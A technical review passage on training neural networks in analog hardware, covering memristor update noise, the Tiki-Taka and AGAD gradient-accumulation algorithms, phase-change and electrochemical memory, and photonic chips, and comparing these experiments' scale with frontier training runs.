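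To update a weight, the hardware multiplies the signal at the weight's input by the error at its output. Systems usually store these values for each layer until they calculate the update. The group avoided this storage by applying the forward signal and the error to the circuit at the same time. A transistor beside each weight receives one signal on its gate and the other on its drain, and produces a current proportional to their product. This current changes the weight.

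A diode acts as the ReLU in the hidden layer. During the forward pass, a one-bit memory records whether each hidden unit is active, which is enough to apply the correct slope in the backward pass. The computer supplies the inputs, applies the output activation function, calculates the output error and controls the switches. The devices handle the forward pass, the backward pass and the multiplication for the update, so the experiment reaches the top rung of the ladder.

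Avoiding the storage introduces a small inaccuracy, because the circuit updates the last layer first and then sends the error back through the new weights, whereas ordinary backpropagation uses the old ones. For example, if the output error is 0.5, the hidden unit's value is 1 and the weight between them is 0.4, the correct hidden error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises the weight to 0.45, so the hidden error becomes 0.225, which is 12.5% too high. A learning rate of 0.01 reduces the discrepancy to 1.25%.

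The task was noisy XOR, with 80 points in four clusters. The network classified all of them correctly after six epochs. With different starting weights, it stalled at 75% accuracy, which the group attributes partly to having the minimum number of hidden units. In simulations of larger networks, updating the layers in turn worked about as well on MNIST as ordinary backpropagation.

The components would have to be much smaller for a network of that size. Each organic device has a channel measuring 200 by 500 micrometres, so the channels for a million weights would cover a tenth of a square metre, not counting the circuits around them. In the experiment, each layer had its own circuit board. Other groups have made electrochemical devices that are compatible with standard chip manufacturing, but this network did not use them.

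Some other recent experiments are similarly small. *Actor–critic networks with analogue memristors mimicking reward-based learning* describes an agent that learns a six-step route to a reward by trial and error. In one version, 18 memristors held all the weights that determined the agent's moves.

### When updates are smaller than the noise

Errors in writing weights matter more in larger networks, because their training depends on very small weight changes that a memristor may not be able to make accurately. In 2025, a Chinese group proposed a solution called error-aware probabilistic updating. According to Rambler's *Разработан способ обучения нейросетей на мемристорах*, a Russian news report, the group found that the changes training requires are typically 10 to 100 times smaller than the errors in writing them.

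The method replaces many small changes with occasional larger ones. Suppose the smallest reliable change to a memristor is 0.1 and the calculated change is 0.002. The computer applies a change of 0.1 with a probability of 2% and otherwise makes no change. After 50 steps, the expected total is 50 × 0.002 = 0.1, but the memristor has received only one pulse on average. The method does not alter calculated changes larger than the smallest reliable change.

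Rambler reports that this reduced the share of parameters updated at each step to less than 0.1%. For ResNet-152, an image network with 152 layers, it was 0.086%. Fewer writes mean less energy and less wear. The random timing adds some noise but keeps the average change correct, whereas the device's errors would swamp the tiny changes if each one were written.

The hardware experiments used much smaller networks than ResNet-152. The group trained networks on a memristor array to remove noise from images and increase their resolution, while the results for ResNet-152 and vision transformers came from simulations. Renaudineau and colleagues list the work among experiments that ran the backward pass in software. They note that the trained network kept its accuracy for 60 hours, which few earlier experiments had tested. Electronics For You's *Memristor Training Cuts AI Energy Costs* reports almost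 a millionfold reduction in energy compared with training on graphics chips, but that figure doesn't show that a complete memristor system has trained a large network that efficiently.

Renaudineau and colleagues' backpropagation experiment shows how noisy updates can change the training procedure. For the bear task, they trained 1,728 weights from scratch on the hardware, using 3,456 memristors. The software that processed the photographs had already been trained on ImageNet.

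Training both memristor layers at once worked poorly. Random changes in the first layer altered the inputs to the second, while random changes in the second altered the error that reached the first. The group instead trained the second layer for 10 epochs with the first layer fixed, then fixed the second and trained the first for another 20. This gave the 90.0% accuracy mentioned above.

Deeper networks may be harder to train this way. In *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* (2026), Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues simulated training a convolutional network to read digits in photographs of house numbers. The simulation used recordings of how 1,268 real memristors responded to pulses. Backpropagation with fixed pulses reached only 31.5% accuracy, while a forward-only method reached 84.9% with the same recordings.

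Besides noise, fixed pulses were a problem because they control the direction of a weight's change but not its size. In simulations without device noise, this restriction alone reduced backpropagation's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.3% to 60.7%. The result suggests that the simplest way of writing weights is poorly suited to training deep networks by backpropagation. It doesn't rule out backpropagation on memristors, because Li and colleagues' transistors could make changes of different sizes.

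Checking and correcting every conductance makes writing more precise but takes extra time and energy. Keeping a digital record of the weights also improves precision, but it needs memory and a processor to update it. The Tiki-Taka algorithms instead accumulate small changes in a second resistive array before transferring them to the weights.

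## Resistive arrays that accumulate gradients in the devices

When a crossbar was trained to recognize handwritten digits in 2018, a computer calculated every weight change and sent it to the chip. The most ambitious analog designs calculate the changes in the array itself, using the random row and column pulses that Gokmen and Vlasov proposed. This requires each device to change only when a row pulse and a column pulse overlap.

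### Pulses that don't overlap

If each row and each column carries a pulse 10% of the time, a device receives two pulses together 1% of the time and a single pulse, at half the switching voltage, 18% of the time. If a half-voltage pulse had a fifth of the effect of a full one, the unwanted changes would add up to 3.6 times the wanted ones.

*Update Disturbance‐Resilient Analog ReRAM Crossbar Arrays for In‐Memory Deep Learning Accelerators* (Choi, Stecconi and colleagues, 2025) describes memristors built at IBM's Zurich laboratory that largely avoid this problem. (ReRAM, or resistive random-access memory, is made from memristors.) A thin filament concentrates the heat in a tiny volume, so switching speeds up very steeply with voltage. Even after 100,000 pulses, half-voltage pulses had on average less than 0.5% of the effect of full ones.

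The group then sent random pulses to several rows and columns of a 5 × 4 array at once and wrote the letter I into it without disturbing the other devices. Their MNIST results come from a simulated network with 203,264 weights, and they did not train a network on the array. The simulated network reached 89.1% accuracy with the measured response to half-voltage pulses and 90.6% when those pulses had no effect. Accuracy fell to 48.8% when half-voltage pulses had a fifth of the effect of full-voltage pulses.

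### Why unequal steps defeat gradient descent

Most memristors also change by different amounts when pulsed up and when pulsed down. Near the top of the conductance range, an upward pulse raises the conductance only slightly, while a downward pulse lowers it a lot. Near the bottom, the reverse is true. The two steps are equal at a point in between, called the symmetry point.

Suppose weights run from −1 to 1. An upward pulse adds 0.1 × (1 − w) to a weight w, and a downward pulse subtracts 0.1 × (1 + w), which puts the symmetry point at zero. A weight that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.55 after an upward pulse and then falls to 0.395 after a downward pulse, although the two pulses should cancel out.

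The errors build up because training keeps sending pulses in both directions, even when the average gradient is zero. Suppose the best value for a weight is 0.5. Half the pulses are upward at that value, and the upward share rises by 5 percentage points for every 0.1 that the weight falls below it. The weight settles at 0.25, where 62.5% of the pulses are upward and add 0.075 each, while 37.5% are downward and subtract 0.125 each, so the two effects balance.

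If g is the gradient from one example and η is the learning rate, ordinary gradient descent changes the weight by −ηg. The device in this example changes it by

−ηg − η|g|w.

The extra term pulls the weight towards zero whatever the sign of g. *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays* (Gokmen and Haensch, 2020) derived a general version of this formula and showed that the extra term acts like a penalty on large weights, with a strength that nobody can control. Steps that shrink equally in both directions do much less harm, because they only change the effective learning rate.

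Adjusting the pulses can't solve the problem either. All the devices in a row share the same row pulses, but each device responds differently.

### A second array for the gradients

Gokmen and Haensch's solution, Tiki-Taka, uses two arrays. Array C holds the weights and does the multiplications for the forward and backward passes. The overlapping pulses go to array A, which accumulates the gradients. The system regularly transfers A's contents to C.

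The pull towards the symmetry point is useful in array A. With the step sizes above, a device that receives equal numbers of upward and downward pulses settles at 0, and one that receives 62.5% upward pulses settles at 0.25. The value in A therefore shows which way the weight should move, and the effects of old pulses fade. As long as the weight in C is below 0.5, A stays positive on average and the transfers raise the weight. Once the weight reaches 0.5, A returns to zero and the weight stops moving.

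In Gokmen and Haensch's simulations, Tiki-Taka with asymmetric devices was as accurate as ordinary gradient descent with ideal ones. The original algorithm needs devices with about 1,000 states, a measure of how many steps fit into the conductance range, but version 2 works with tens. Version 2 reads A one row at a time and adds the readings to a digital running total for each weight. When a total crosses a threshold, the system sends one pulse to the matching device in C. Handling one row at a time takes far less digital arithmetic than a full digital update.

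### Finding each device's zero

Tiki-Taka depends on treating each device's symmetry point as zero. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements* that, for a broad class of devices, the algorithm converges when the symmetry point is at zero. In one of their simulations, moving the symmetry point far enough from zero made Tiki-Taka perform worse than plain gradient descent.

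Version 2 stores the symmetry points in an array of reference devices and subtracts them from the readings. *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which reference errors of about 5% of the weight range raised the error in the trained weights from about 5% to 9%. Real memristors usually have programming errors at least as large as those reference errors.

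Rasch and colleagues first tried chopping, a technique that circuit designers use to cancel constant offsets. The system periodically reverses the sign of the gradients it sends to A, then reverses the sign of the readings to compensate. If A holds −0.2 and the reference error adds 0.7, the reading is 0.5, which has the wrong sign. With the gradients reversed, A holds 0.2 and the reading is 0.9, which becomes −0.9 after the correction. Adding 0.5 and −0.9 cancels the error and gives −0.4, twice the right value. But learning is slow because half the readings still push the weight the wrong way.

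Their other algorithm, analog gradient accumulation with dynamic reference (AGAD), keeps chopping but replaces the reference array with a digital running average of each device's recent readings. Each time the sign flips, the latest average becomes the new reference. The system measures how far the device has moved since the flip, so it doesn't need to know the symmetry point.

Reference errors had no effect on AGAD in the simulations. The group estimates that updating a 512 × 512 array would take 62 nanoseconds, compared with about 3,000 if a digital processor accumulated the gradients.

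### AGAD on eight memristors

In September 2026, Lee, Solomon and colleagues at IBM and Pohang University of Science and Technology (POSTECH) in South Korea reported the first hardware implementation of AGAD in *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array*.

Each cell contains one memristor and four transistors, with one pair of transistors controlling current in each direction. Current flows only when both transistors in a pair are on, which requires signals from both the row and the column. The cell therefore blocks the stray half-voltage pulses that Choi and colleagues designed their memristors to withstand. It takes up about four times the area of a one-transistor cell.

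The first experiment used two cells, one for A and one for C, with a constant input and error. The weight moved in the right direction, both up and down. Next, the group trained a single weight to fit a straight line to 100 noisy data points, with a target of −0.33.

The largest experiment trained four weights with eight memristors, using one 2 × 2 array for A and another for C. The aim was to bring the weights along one diagonal to −0.5. The final loss, a mean squared error, was 0.005, so the typical error was about 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. The memristors averaged only 8.8 states, so a pulse near the symmetry point changed a weight by about 0.23. The final weights were therefore about as accurate as steps of that size allow.

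The network had no hidden layer or activation function and didn't classify anything, though the paper calls this neural network training. Training reached target weights that Lee and colleagues had chosen in advance, which shows that AGAD's cycle of accumulating, reading and transferring gradients works on real devices with very few states.

A computer stored the running totals, averages and references, and controlled when C was updated. In the two-cell test, the sign of the product of signal and error determined which line received a pulse. So the memristors accumulated the gradients, but overlapping pulses do not seem to have calculated them.

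The paper's largest network, a vision transformer with about 4.6 million parameters, was simulated. On CIFAR-10, AGAD needed far fewer transfer pulses than earlier versions of Tiki-Taka. However, the simulation settings give each device 40 states, more than four times the measured average.

Scaling up would also take a lot of digital memory. For a 256 × 256 array, Lee and colleagues assume six bits each for the running total, the average and the reference, or about 1.2 million bits in all. They expect the digital circuits to use more energy than the analog ones.

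Wear is another concern. In Rasch and colleagues' simulations, the busiest devices in A received up to four pulses per training example, around 10,000 times as many as those in the weight array. At that rate, 100 million examples would subject the busiest devices to 400 million pulses. Choi and colleagues tested their memristors for just over 100 million cycles.

### Phase-change memory with simulated capacitors

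IBM had already trained much larger networks using phase-change memory, which stores a weight by switching a material between a conducting, crystalline state and a resistive, disordered one. Pulses can raise the conductance gradually, but lowering it takes a reset that erases all earlier changes. Gokmen and Haensch therefore consider this memory unsuitable for Tiki-Taka.

Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalent-accuracy accelerated neural-network training using analogue memory*, combined it with capacitors, whose charge is easy to raise or lower in small steps but leaks away over time. Each weight is

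W = F × (G⁺ − G⁻) + (g⁺ − g⁻),

where G⁺ and G⁻ are the conductances of two phase-change devices, g⁺ and g⁻ come from the capacitor circuit, and F is a fixed factor such as 3. If the phase-change pair differs by 0.2 and the capacitor part contributes 0.05, the weight is 0.65. The capacitor part takes the frequent small updates, and the system transfers the result to the phase-change devices only once every few thousand images.

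The number of weights follows from the device counts in *Accelerating Deep Learning with Analog Memory* (Narayanan, Burr and colleagues, 2019), a slide presentation by members of the same team.

| Dataset | Phase-change devices | Weights | What the experiment trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 329,770 | 164,885 | Whole network |
| MNIST with noisy backgrounds | 330,370 | 165,185 | Whole network |
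| CIFAR-10 | 40,980 | 20,490 | Final layer only |
| CIFAR-100 | 409,800 | 204,900 | Final layer only |

For the two CIFAR datasets, the earlier layers were pretrained in software on ImageNet, so the largest experiment trained only a single layer to sort image features into 100 classes. The MNIST networks are more impressive because they learned from the pixels. Narayanan and colleagues report 98% accuracy for them, equivalent to software. An earlier paper, *Experimental Demonstration and Tolerancing of a Large-Scale Neural Network*, reported only 82.9% for an MNIST network with the same number of weights (164,885) but no capacitors, although that network learned from just 5,000 images.

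According to IBM Research's *The future of AI needs better compute*, real phase-change devices held every weight, but software simulated the capacitors and other conventional circuits. The gradients therefore accumulated in software. The experiment is strong evidence that unreliable memory can hold a network's weights as it learns, but not that an array can do its own updates. IBM estimated a hundredfold improvement in energy efficiency over graphics chips, but for chips still at an early stage of design.

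### One ReRAM array for training and inference

In *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*, Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025) tested whether the Zurich group's memristors could change easily enough for training and still keep their values for inference. The accelerator is an array of 32 devices, eight rows by four columns.

To test the array for inference, the group programmed the devices to 35 conductance levels, checking and correcting each one. The levels were still distinguishable ten minutes later, with an average overlap of 9.6% between neighbouring levels. To test it for training, they sent every device the same sequence of pulses without corrections. The devices averaged 22 states, and the size of a single step varied by about 90% of its average.

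All the neural networks in the paper were simulated using these measurements, and none was trained on the array itself. A network with 235,000 parameters reached 96.9% accuracy on MNIST using AGAD, compared with 98.3% for ordinary digital training. Making the simulated devices symmetric on average raised accuracy to 97.6%, which helped more than reducing their noise or giving them more states. A text-prediction network with 79,000 parameters came within about 0.7% of the digital version's perplexity. The measurements support the claim that one type of memristor could serve both purposes.

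### Electrochemical memory

Electrochemical memory changes the conductance of a channel by moving ions into or out of it, much as a battery charges and discharges. The conductance rises and falls in unusually even steps, so plain gradient descent can work without a second array.

In *In situ Parallel Training of Analog Neural Network Using Electrochemical Random-Access Memory* (2021), Li, Xiao and colleagues trained a 3 × 3 array at Sandia National Laboratories and Stanford. Its nine weights learned the logic functions AND, OR and NAND at once. Each weight had one switch controlled by its row and another controlled by its column, and it changed only while both were on. For an input of 1, the row switch stayed on for 10 milliseconds and the column switch for a time proportional to the error. An input of 0 left the weight unchanged.

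The overlap in time multiplies the signal by the error, so the whole array updated in parallel in only two steps, one for increases and one for decreases. It learned all 12 input-output cases in an average of eight epochs from six different starting points. Software calculated the activation function and the error. The network had only one layer, so training did not require sending the error back through any weights.

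In *Open-loop analog programmable electrochemical memory array*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a larger network at Zhejiang University. The network used 60 devices in a 10 × 10 array, one for each weight, to classify mushrooms as poisonous or edible from ten characteristics. Its accuracy was 99.4%, the same as software, but this was measured on the whole database of 8,124 mushrooms rather than a separate test set. Software calculated the gradients and activation functions, then changed each weight with a single pulse. The group's CIFAR-10 result of 87.1% comes from a simulation.

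Electrochemical arrays are still small. The review *Electrochemical random-access memory* lists arrays from 2 × 2 to 32 × 32, but the experimenters operated only a 5 × 5 section of one of the 32 × 32 arrays.

### Smaller tasks, larger simulations

In these experiments, tasks generally get smaller as the devices take on more of the training.

| Experiment | Weights trained with real devices | Weight update | Hardware task | Largest simulated network |
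|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambrogio and colleagues | Up to 204,900 | Simulated capacitors, then transfer to real devices | Digits and photographs | Not applicable |
| Chen and colleagues | 60 | Calculated in software | Mushrooms | Eight-layer image network |
| Li and colleagues, Sandia | 9 | Calculated and applied in the array | Logic functions | Not applicable |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 | Gradients accumulated in the array, filtered digitally | Reaching target weights | About 4.6 million parameters |
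| Falcone and colleagues | None | Not applicable | Device measurements | 235,000 parameters |

The devices in the organic circuit that solved XOR also did most of the training, but the circuit had only nine parameters.

*Face classification using electronic synapses* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2017) is a partial exception. The team used parallel training on a 1,024-cell memristor array to classify greyscale photographs of faces. But the Sandia and Stanford researchers describe their later experiment as the first scalable parallel training with updates of this kind, so the two groups may define "parallel" differently.

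The pattern arises partly because a computer can correct for unusual devices one at a time, whereas a parallel update sends the same pulses to a whole row or column. Parallel updates therefore need more uniform devices or an algorithm that tolerates their differences. Large uniform arrays are hard to make with new materials. Li and colleagues at Sandia chose logic functions because they had so few devices.

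It is less clear how far the simulations can be trusted. The Sandia experiment closely matched its simulation, including how each weight changed during training, but it used nine unusually predictable devices. In 2018, IBM Research argued that using real memory devices for every weight was essential because models often fail to capture how much such devices vary. IBM's more recent ReRAM simulations include measured variation, but Falcone and colleagues' model extrapolates from 32 devices to a network with 235,000 parameters.

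Even the simulated networks are small by digital standards. Rasch and colleagues explain that calculating every pulse for every weight takes too long for larger networks. Their main tests used networks with 77,000 to 235,000 parameters, and they trained a 4.3-million-parameter transformer only briefly, without tuning its settings.

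## The experiments side by side, and against frontier training runs

Resistive arrays that do more of their own training tend to hold fewer weights. Optical hardware follows a similar pattern, with one large exception, fully forward mode, in which light carried the error through more than a million phases. The table lists the main experiments by the number of device settings they trained. The last column uses the 6 × N × D rule. "Per pass" means one trip through the training set, which a full run repeats many times.

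| Experiment | Year | Trained physical parameters | All trained parameters | Task | Accuracy and baseline | Left to a computer | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical DFA transformer | 2024 | 0 | 1.07 billion | Film dialogue | Learned more slowly than backpropagation | Forward pass, most of the backward pass, updates | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Organic circuit | 2024 | 9 | 9 | Noisy XOR | 100%; guessing 50% | Output activation and error, switching | 3 × 10⁴ |
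| Nokia chip | 2025 | 24 | 24 | Points in a square | 92.5%; about the same for a digital copy | Output activation, loss, updates | 3 × 10⁵ |
| Oxford vapour cell | 2025 | 25 | 25 | Points in rings | 100%; guessing 50% | Loss, gradient products, updates | 6 × 10⁴ per pass |
| Stanford mesh | 2023 | 36 | 36 | Points in crescents | 94%; 98% with phases from a simulation | Activations, subtraction, updates | 2 × 10⁵ |
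| MIT chip | 2024 | 132 | 132 | Six vowels | 92.5%; same for a digital network | Nudges, loss, updates | 4 × 10⁵ per pass |
| Cornell crystal | 2022 | About 250 | About 260 | Seven vowels | 93%; nearly 100% for a linear model | Backward pass, updates | 2 × 10³ per example |
| Memristor crossbar | 2018 | 3,996 | 3,996 | MNIST at 8 × 8 pixels | 91.7%; 94.1% in an ideal simulation | Activations, backward pass, updates | 2 × 10⁹ |
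| IBM phase-change memory | 2018 | 164,885 | 164,885 | MNIST | 98%; same in software | Simulated capacitors and other circuits | 6 × 10¹⁰ per pass |
| EPFL free-space optics | 2026 | 1.00 million | About 1 million | MNIST | 91.5%; nearly 90% for a linear classifier | Backward pass, updates | 4 × 10¹¹ per pass |
| Fully forward mode | 2024 | 1.28 million | 1.28 million | Fashion-MNIST, half the usual data | 92.5%; 96.0% for an ideal digital model | Output error, updates | 2 × 10¹¹ per pass |

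Published parameter counts can differ even for the same chip. The designers of the MIT chip count 132 trained settings, but *Large-scale photonic interferometric complex-valued processors capable of wavelength division multiplexing* lists 114. The lower count seems to leave out the six output phases in each of the chip's three meshes, which would account for the difference of 18.

"Large-scale" is also a relative term in this field. Kita and colleagues, who work mainly at the Japanese company NTT, use it for a 16 × 16 mesh. Nanowerk (2026) uses it for the spiking system from Xidian University, which has 272 adjustable connections.

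### Working out the training compute

The Nokia network trained on 50 points 40 times, or 2,000 examples. With 24 weights, that comes to 24 × 2,000 × 6 = 288,000 FLOP. The memristor crossbar, with 3,996 weights, trained on 80,000 images, which comes to 1.9 billion FLOP, nearly 7,000 times as much.

For the transformer, the table counts all 58 million predictions made in training, which gives 1.07 billion × 58 million × 6, or 3.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting each of the 1.2 million tokens once per epoch would give 1.07 billion × 2.4 million × 6, or 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is too low because the overlapping windows repeated each token about 24 times per epoch.

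The running time supports the higher figure. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* reports that the optical device ran at 1,460 frames a second during this task. Even with four exposures per projection, 2.4 million projections would have taken less than two hours, but the run took 20. The higher figure would have taken 44 hours on the same assumption, so either the device needed fewer exposures per projection or the higher figure is too high by about a factor of two.

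In the largest training run in the table, the optical device performed only about 0.1% of the operations, and the rest were digital. The device ran at about 6 billion operations per second, which comes to 4 × 10¹⁴ operations in 20 hours.

The rule can also undercount operations for photonic hardware, because it treats a phase shift as a weight. Each layer of the Stanford network multiplies by a 4 × 4 matrix of complex numbers. For each layer, a computer would need 16 complex multiplications, at eight operations each, for each of the three jobs in training. Over three layers, that makes 1,152 operations per training point, compared with 216 by the rule. A run of 1,000 points takes about 1.2 million operations instead of 216,000. If the run took the full 31 hours, the system did the equivalent of about ten operations per second.

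The ambiguity is much greater in free space, where light from each pixel spreads over many others on its way to the camera. Simulating this efficiently, with fast Fourier transforms, would take a computer about 28 million operations per layer for the fully forward mode network, nearly 90 times the rule's count for the forward pass. Multiplying by the full 160,000 × 160,000 matrix would take about 640,000 times the rule's count. Nobody would program it that way, but it gives a generous upper limit of 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations for one pass through the 30,000 images.

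### The distance to the frontier

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a database of training runs. In 2026 it listed Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about

- 2 × 10²¹ times the Nokia run,
- 3 × 10¹⁷ times the memristor crossbar run,
- 1.4 × 10⁹ times the optical DFA run, or about 10¹² times the part of it that light performed.

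The frontier figures are estimates too. In an earlier list of 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI grades each estimate by how much the developer has disclosed. It puts Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in the most reliable category and GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in a less certain one. Where developers say too little about a model's size, data or hardware, Epoch usually infers the compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute it already knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

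Larger runs have probably taken place since. Informal estimates put the biggest 2026 models a little above 10²⁷ FLOP, though their developers have not confirmed this. The hardware for such runs exists. Epoch AI describes the largest known AI data centre as equivalent to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, they would perform 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. A run of that size would multiply each of the ratios above by four.

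For the chips, an uncertainty of a factor of four, or even a hundred, makes little difference to a gap of 10²¹. For free-space optics, the method of counting matters more than any uncertainty about the frontier, but even by the most generous count, one pass of the fully forward mode network takes less than a billionth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

The gap looks smaller when measured in parameters. GLM-5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in 2026, has 744 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion of them per token. Its total is about 700 times that of the optically trained transformer, or 37 times if we count only the parameters GLM-5 uses per token. GLM-5 has about 580,000 times as many parameters as the fully forward mode network has phases, and 31 billion times as many as the Nokia chip has weights.

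The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in parameters because frontier models also learn from far more data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, 380 times as many as the optically trained transformer. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 100 million times as much as the transformer's. Dividing that compute by six and by the number of parameters gives about 15.6 trillion tokens of text. The optically trained transformer learned from 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue, so its training run was very small despite its billion parameters.

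### How hard the tasks were

Six of the eleven experiments in the table classified points or vowels, with at most 12 numbers describing each example, compared with 784 for an MNIST image. These six tasks are good tests of whether a training method works, because the experimenters can see exactly where it goes wrong, but they provide almost no evidence of whether the hardware could learn something difficult.

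Of the four image networks in the table, only IBM's matched the accuracy of an ordinary small digital network, and software simulated much of the IBM network's circuitry.

Some recent work uses even easier tests. For the chip-scale version of their optical network, Li and colleagues used only four of the ten MNIST digits and reached 94% on the validation images, where guessing would get about 25%. They fabricated the trained design as a fixed structure. It sent light to the right places, but the spots were broader than in the simulation and spilled over their target areas.

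Small datasets also make differences between hardware and software hard to interpret. *LightIN* describes a programmable photonic chip that identifies iris species using a network trained on a computer. Accuracy was 94.67% in software and 93.33% on the chip. The dataset has 150 flowers, so if both scores cover all of them, the difference is two flowers.

Language modelling is the only task in the table that frontier models also learn, but the optically trained transformer learned a much simpler version, with a tiny vocabulary and very short passages. Tests for frontier models now include GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and FrontierMath, which includes research-level mathematics. A network that produces loosely connected film dialogue would score no better than chance on them.

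### When digital networks were this small

Networks with a few hundred adjustable weights date from the late 1950s, and some of them were analog machines. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron stored its weights in potentiometers, which electric motors turned during training. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a digital network with nearly 10,000 parameters to read handwritten postcodes, so by then digital networks were already larger than the 2018 crossbar. They had passed a billion parameters by 2019, the year GPT-2 was released.

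We can't predict the growth of photonic training by matching it to digital training around 1960 and counting forward from there. Digital networks grew because an enormous industry was already making transistors smaller, faster and cheaper for other reasons, and optical components can't shrink in the same way. But today's experimenters have advantages that Rosenblatt lacked, including commercial chip foundries, large datasets and working training algorithms. The dates of early digital milestones don't show which of these differences will matter more.

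### Limits set by physics

Optical components take up a lot of chip area. The chips use infrared light with a wavelength of about 1.5 micrometres, and an interferometer has to be much longer than that to split the light, delay it and recombine it. The units in Pai and colleagues' Stanford mesh are 625 micrometres long. The MIT chip fits its 132 settings into 34 square millimetres, or about four per square millimetre. Ranjan and colleagues estimate that their unbuilt design would need a chip 18 millimetres square for 1,796 parameters, or 5.5 per square millimetre. At that density, a billion parameters would cover about 180 square metres of silicon.

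Microrings take up much less space, but each one works only near its resonant wavelength, which varies with temperature and tiny manufacturing errors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online training and pruning of multi-wavelength photonic neural networks*, say this variation fundamentally limits how large and efficient such networks can be. The usual remedies are to tune the rings with heat, which uses power, or to correct them after fabrication, which adds manufacturing steps.

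Free-space optics avoids the area problem by putting the phases on a display panel. Both networks with a million phases did this, but each reused a single panel for successive layers, so neither held more than about 200,000 phases at once.

Loss of light limits how many layers a photonic network can have. In *Scaling up for end-to-end on-chip photonic neural network inference*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) identify two obstacles to larger chips: optical activation functions are hard to connect in a long chain, and the size of the optical matrix limits the size of the input. They address the first by converting the light to an electrical signal and back at each activation, which can leave the signal stronger. Nokia supplies fresh light to each layer for a similar purpose, and both approaches rely on electronics to make the added depth possible.

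Noise limits precision. If a detector receives n photons on average, the count varies by about √n, so halving the relative error takes four times as much light. Reducing the error to one part in 256, the precision of an eight-bit number, takes about 65,000 photons per reading. Fischer and colleagues note that thermal and material noise often makes analog hardware less precise than ordinary 32-bit digital arithmetic.

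This kind of noise did not limit the size of the Nokia chip, however. In *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training*, training succeeded even though the manufacturing differences between weight devices reached 14% of the full range, compared with 0.4% for one step of the chip's eight-bit converters. Chip area looks like the more serious physical obstacle to very large photonic networks, but the experiments so far have been well below that limit.

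### Wires, heat and calibration

A photonic chip normally needs a separate electrical connection for each adjustable device. The Nokia circuit board has 2.5 amplifiers per weight, and at that rate a million weights would need 2.5 million amplifiers.

Crossbars have a great advantage in wiring because their devices share row and column lines. An array with 128 rows and 64 columns has 8,192 memristors but only 192 of these lines, plus the lines that control its transistors. This is probably one reason researchers could train thousands of weights on a crossbar in 2018, but still only dozens on photonic chips with a physical backward pass in 2025.

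Interference also increases with the number of connections. In the NTT mesh, which has 288 control pins, setting one phase disturbs many others. Its heaters warm their neighbours, and the devices share a ground wire with a resistance of about 10 ohms at critical points, so when one heater draws more current, the voltage across the others changes slightly.

Kita and colleagues fitted a digital model to the chip and used it to choose better phases for MNIST. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in the chip's outputs before the phases were changed, but only 60% afterward, because the interference had changed with them. With the new phases, the chip classified only 68.3% of the digits correctly.

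They then fitted the model to measurements taken while they randomly disturbed the phases. The new model was slightly less accurate at the starting point (87%) but just as accurate after the update. MNIST accuracy rose to 79%, close to what the group calculated for an ideal circuit of the same design, so better calibration solved most of the problem at this size.

It may not do so at larger sizes. In the group's simulations, heat from neighbouring devices made the implemented matrix less accurate as the mesh grew, at every strength of interference they tried. The simulations left out voltage drops on the shared wire and applied no correction, so they show how the error from heat grows when it is left uncorrected. Training on the device could compensate for some of the interference, since it uses the chip's real output, but each update would still disturb phases it was not meant to change.

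Measurement is another engineering limit, and it was the main one for the Stanford group, which used a moving camera. Detectors built into the chip would be faster but would need their own wires and converters.

### Experiments built to test an idea

Some of the networks are small because their builders did not need larger ones. Pai and colleagues were testing whether light measurements could supply a useful gradient, and a 4 × 4 matrix was enough for that. They noted in their 2022 preprint that photonic networks for inference had already reached 64 × 64 in commercial settings, so a matrix with 256 times as many entries was already possible.

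The Nokia preprint's stated main aim is to make training robust and repeatable. It describes a general photonic processor that could compete with graphics chips as a distant goal, and suggests starting with applications where the signal is already light, such as correcting distortion in optical fibres. Correcting that distortion doesn't require a large network.

Commercial priorities have also played a part. Lightmatter, an American company, has built a photonic processor for AI and described it in *A New Kind of Computer* (2025). According to the foreword, today's problem is connecting millions of chips, and the company is fully committed to solving it. So one of the companies best placed to build large photonic processors is using light mainly to move data between digital ones.

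Fischer and colleagues argue that digital chips dominate AI mainly because they are easy to manufacture and program and have a mature industry behind them, not because other materials are fundamentally incapable. This explanation is reasonable for networks with 24 or 36 parameters but less convincing for a billion, where the area of silicon alone would be a problem for integrated photonics. More money would almost certainly produce larger demonstrations, but it would not by itself reduce the area each interferometer takes up.

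### Larger chips that do not train

Chips built to run finished networks give some idea of how large a training chip could be with existing manufacturing. Kita and colleagues list a Lightelligence processor with a 64 × 64 matrix and 8,192 control pins, which its makers tested on optimisation problems. Lightmatter's processor has four 128 × 128 matrices, which hold 65,536 weights if each entry is a separate weight, about 2,700 times as many as the Nokia chip.

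According to Kita and colleagues, the optics in Lightmatter's design generate and copy the light signals, and electrical circuits do the multiplying and adding. Kita and colleagues have a competing design, but their description suggests that the largest "photonic" matrix got that large partly because electronics did the hardest work.

Three smaller meshes in the same comparison show how much electronics can contribute to a score.

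| Mesh | Control pins | Photonic parameters | Electronic parameters | MNIST accuracy |
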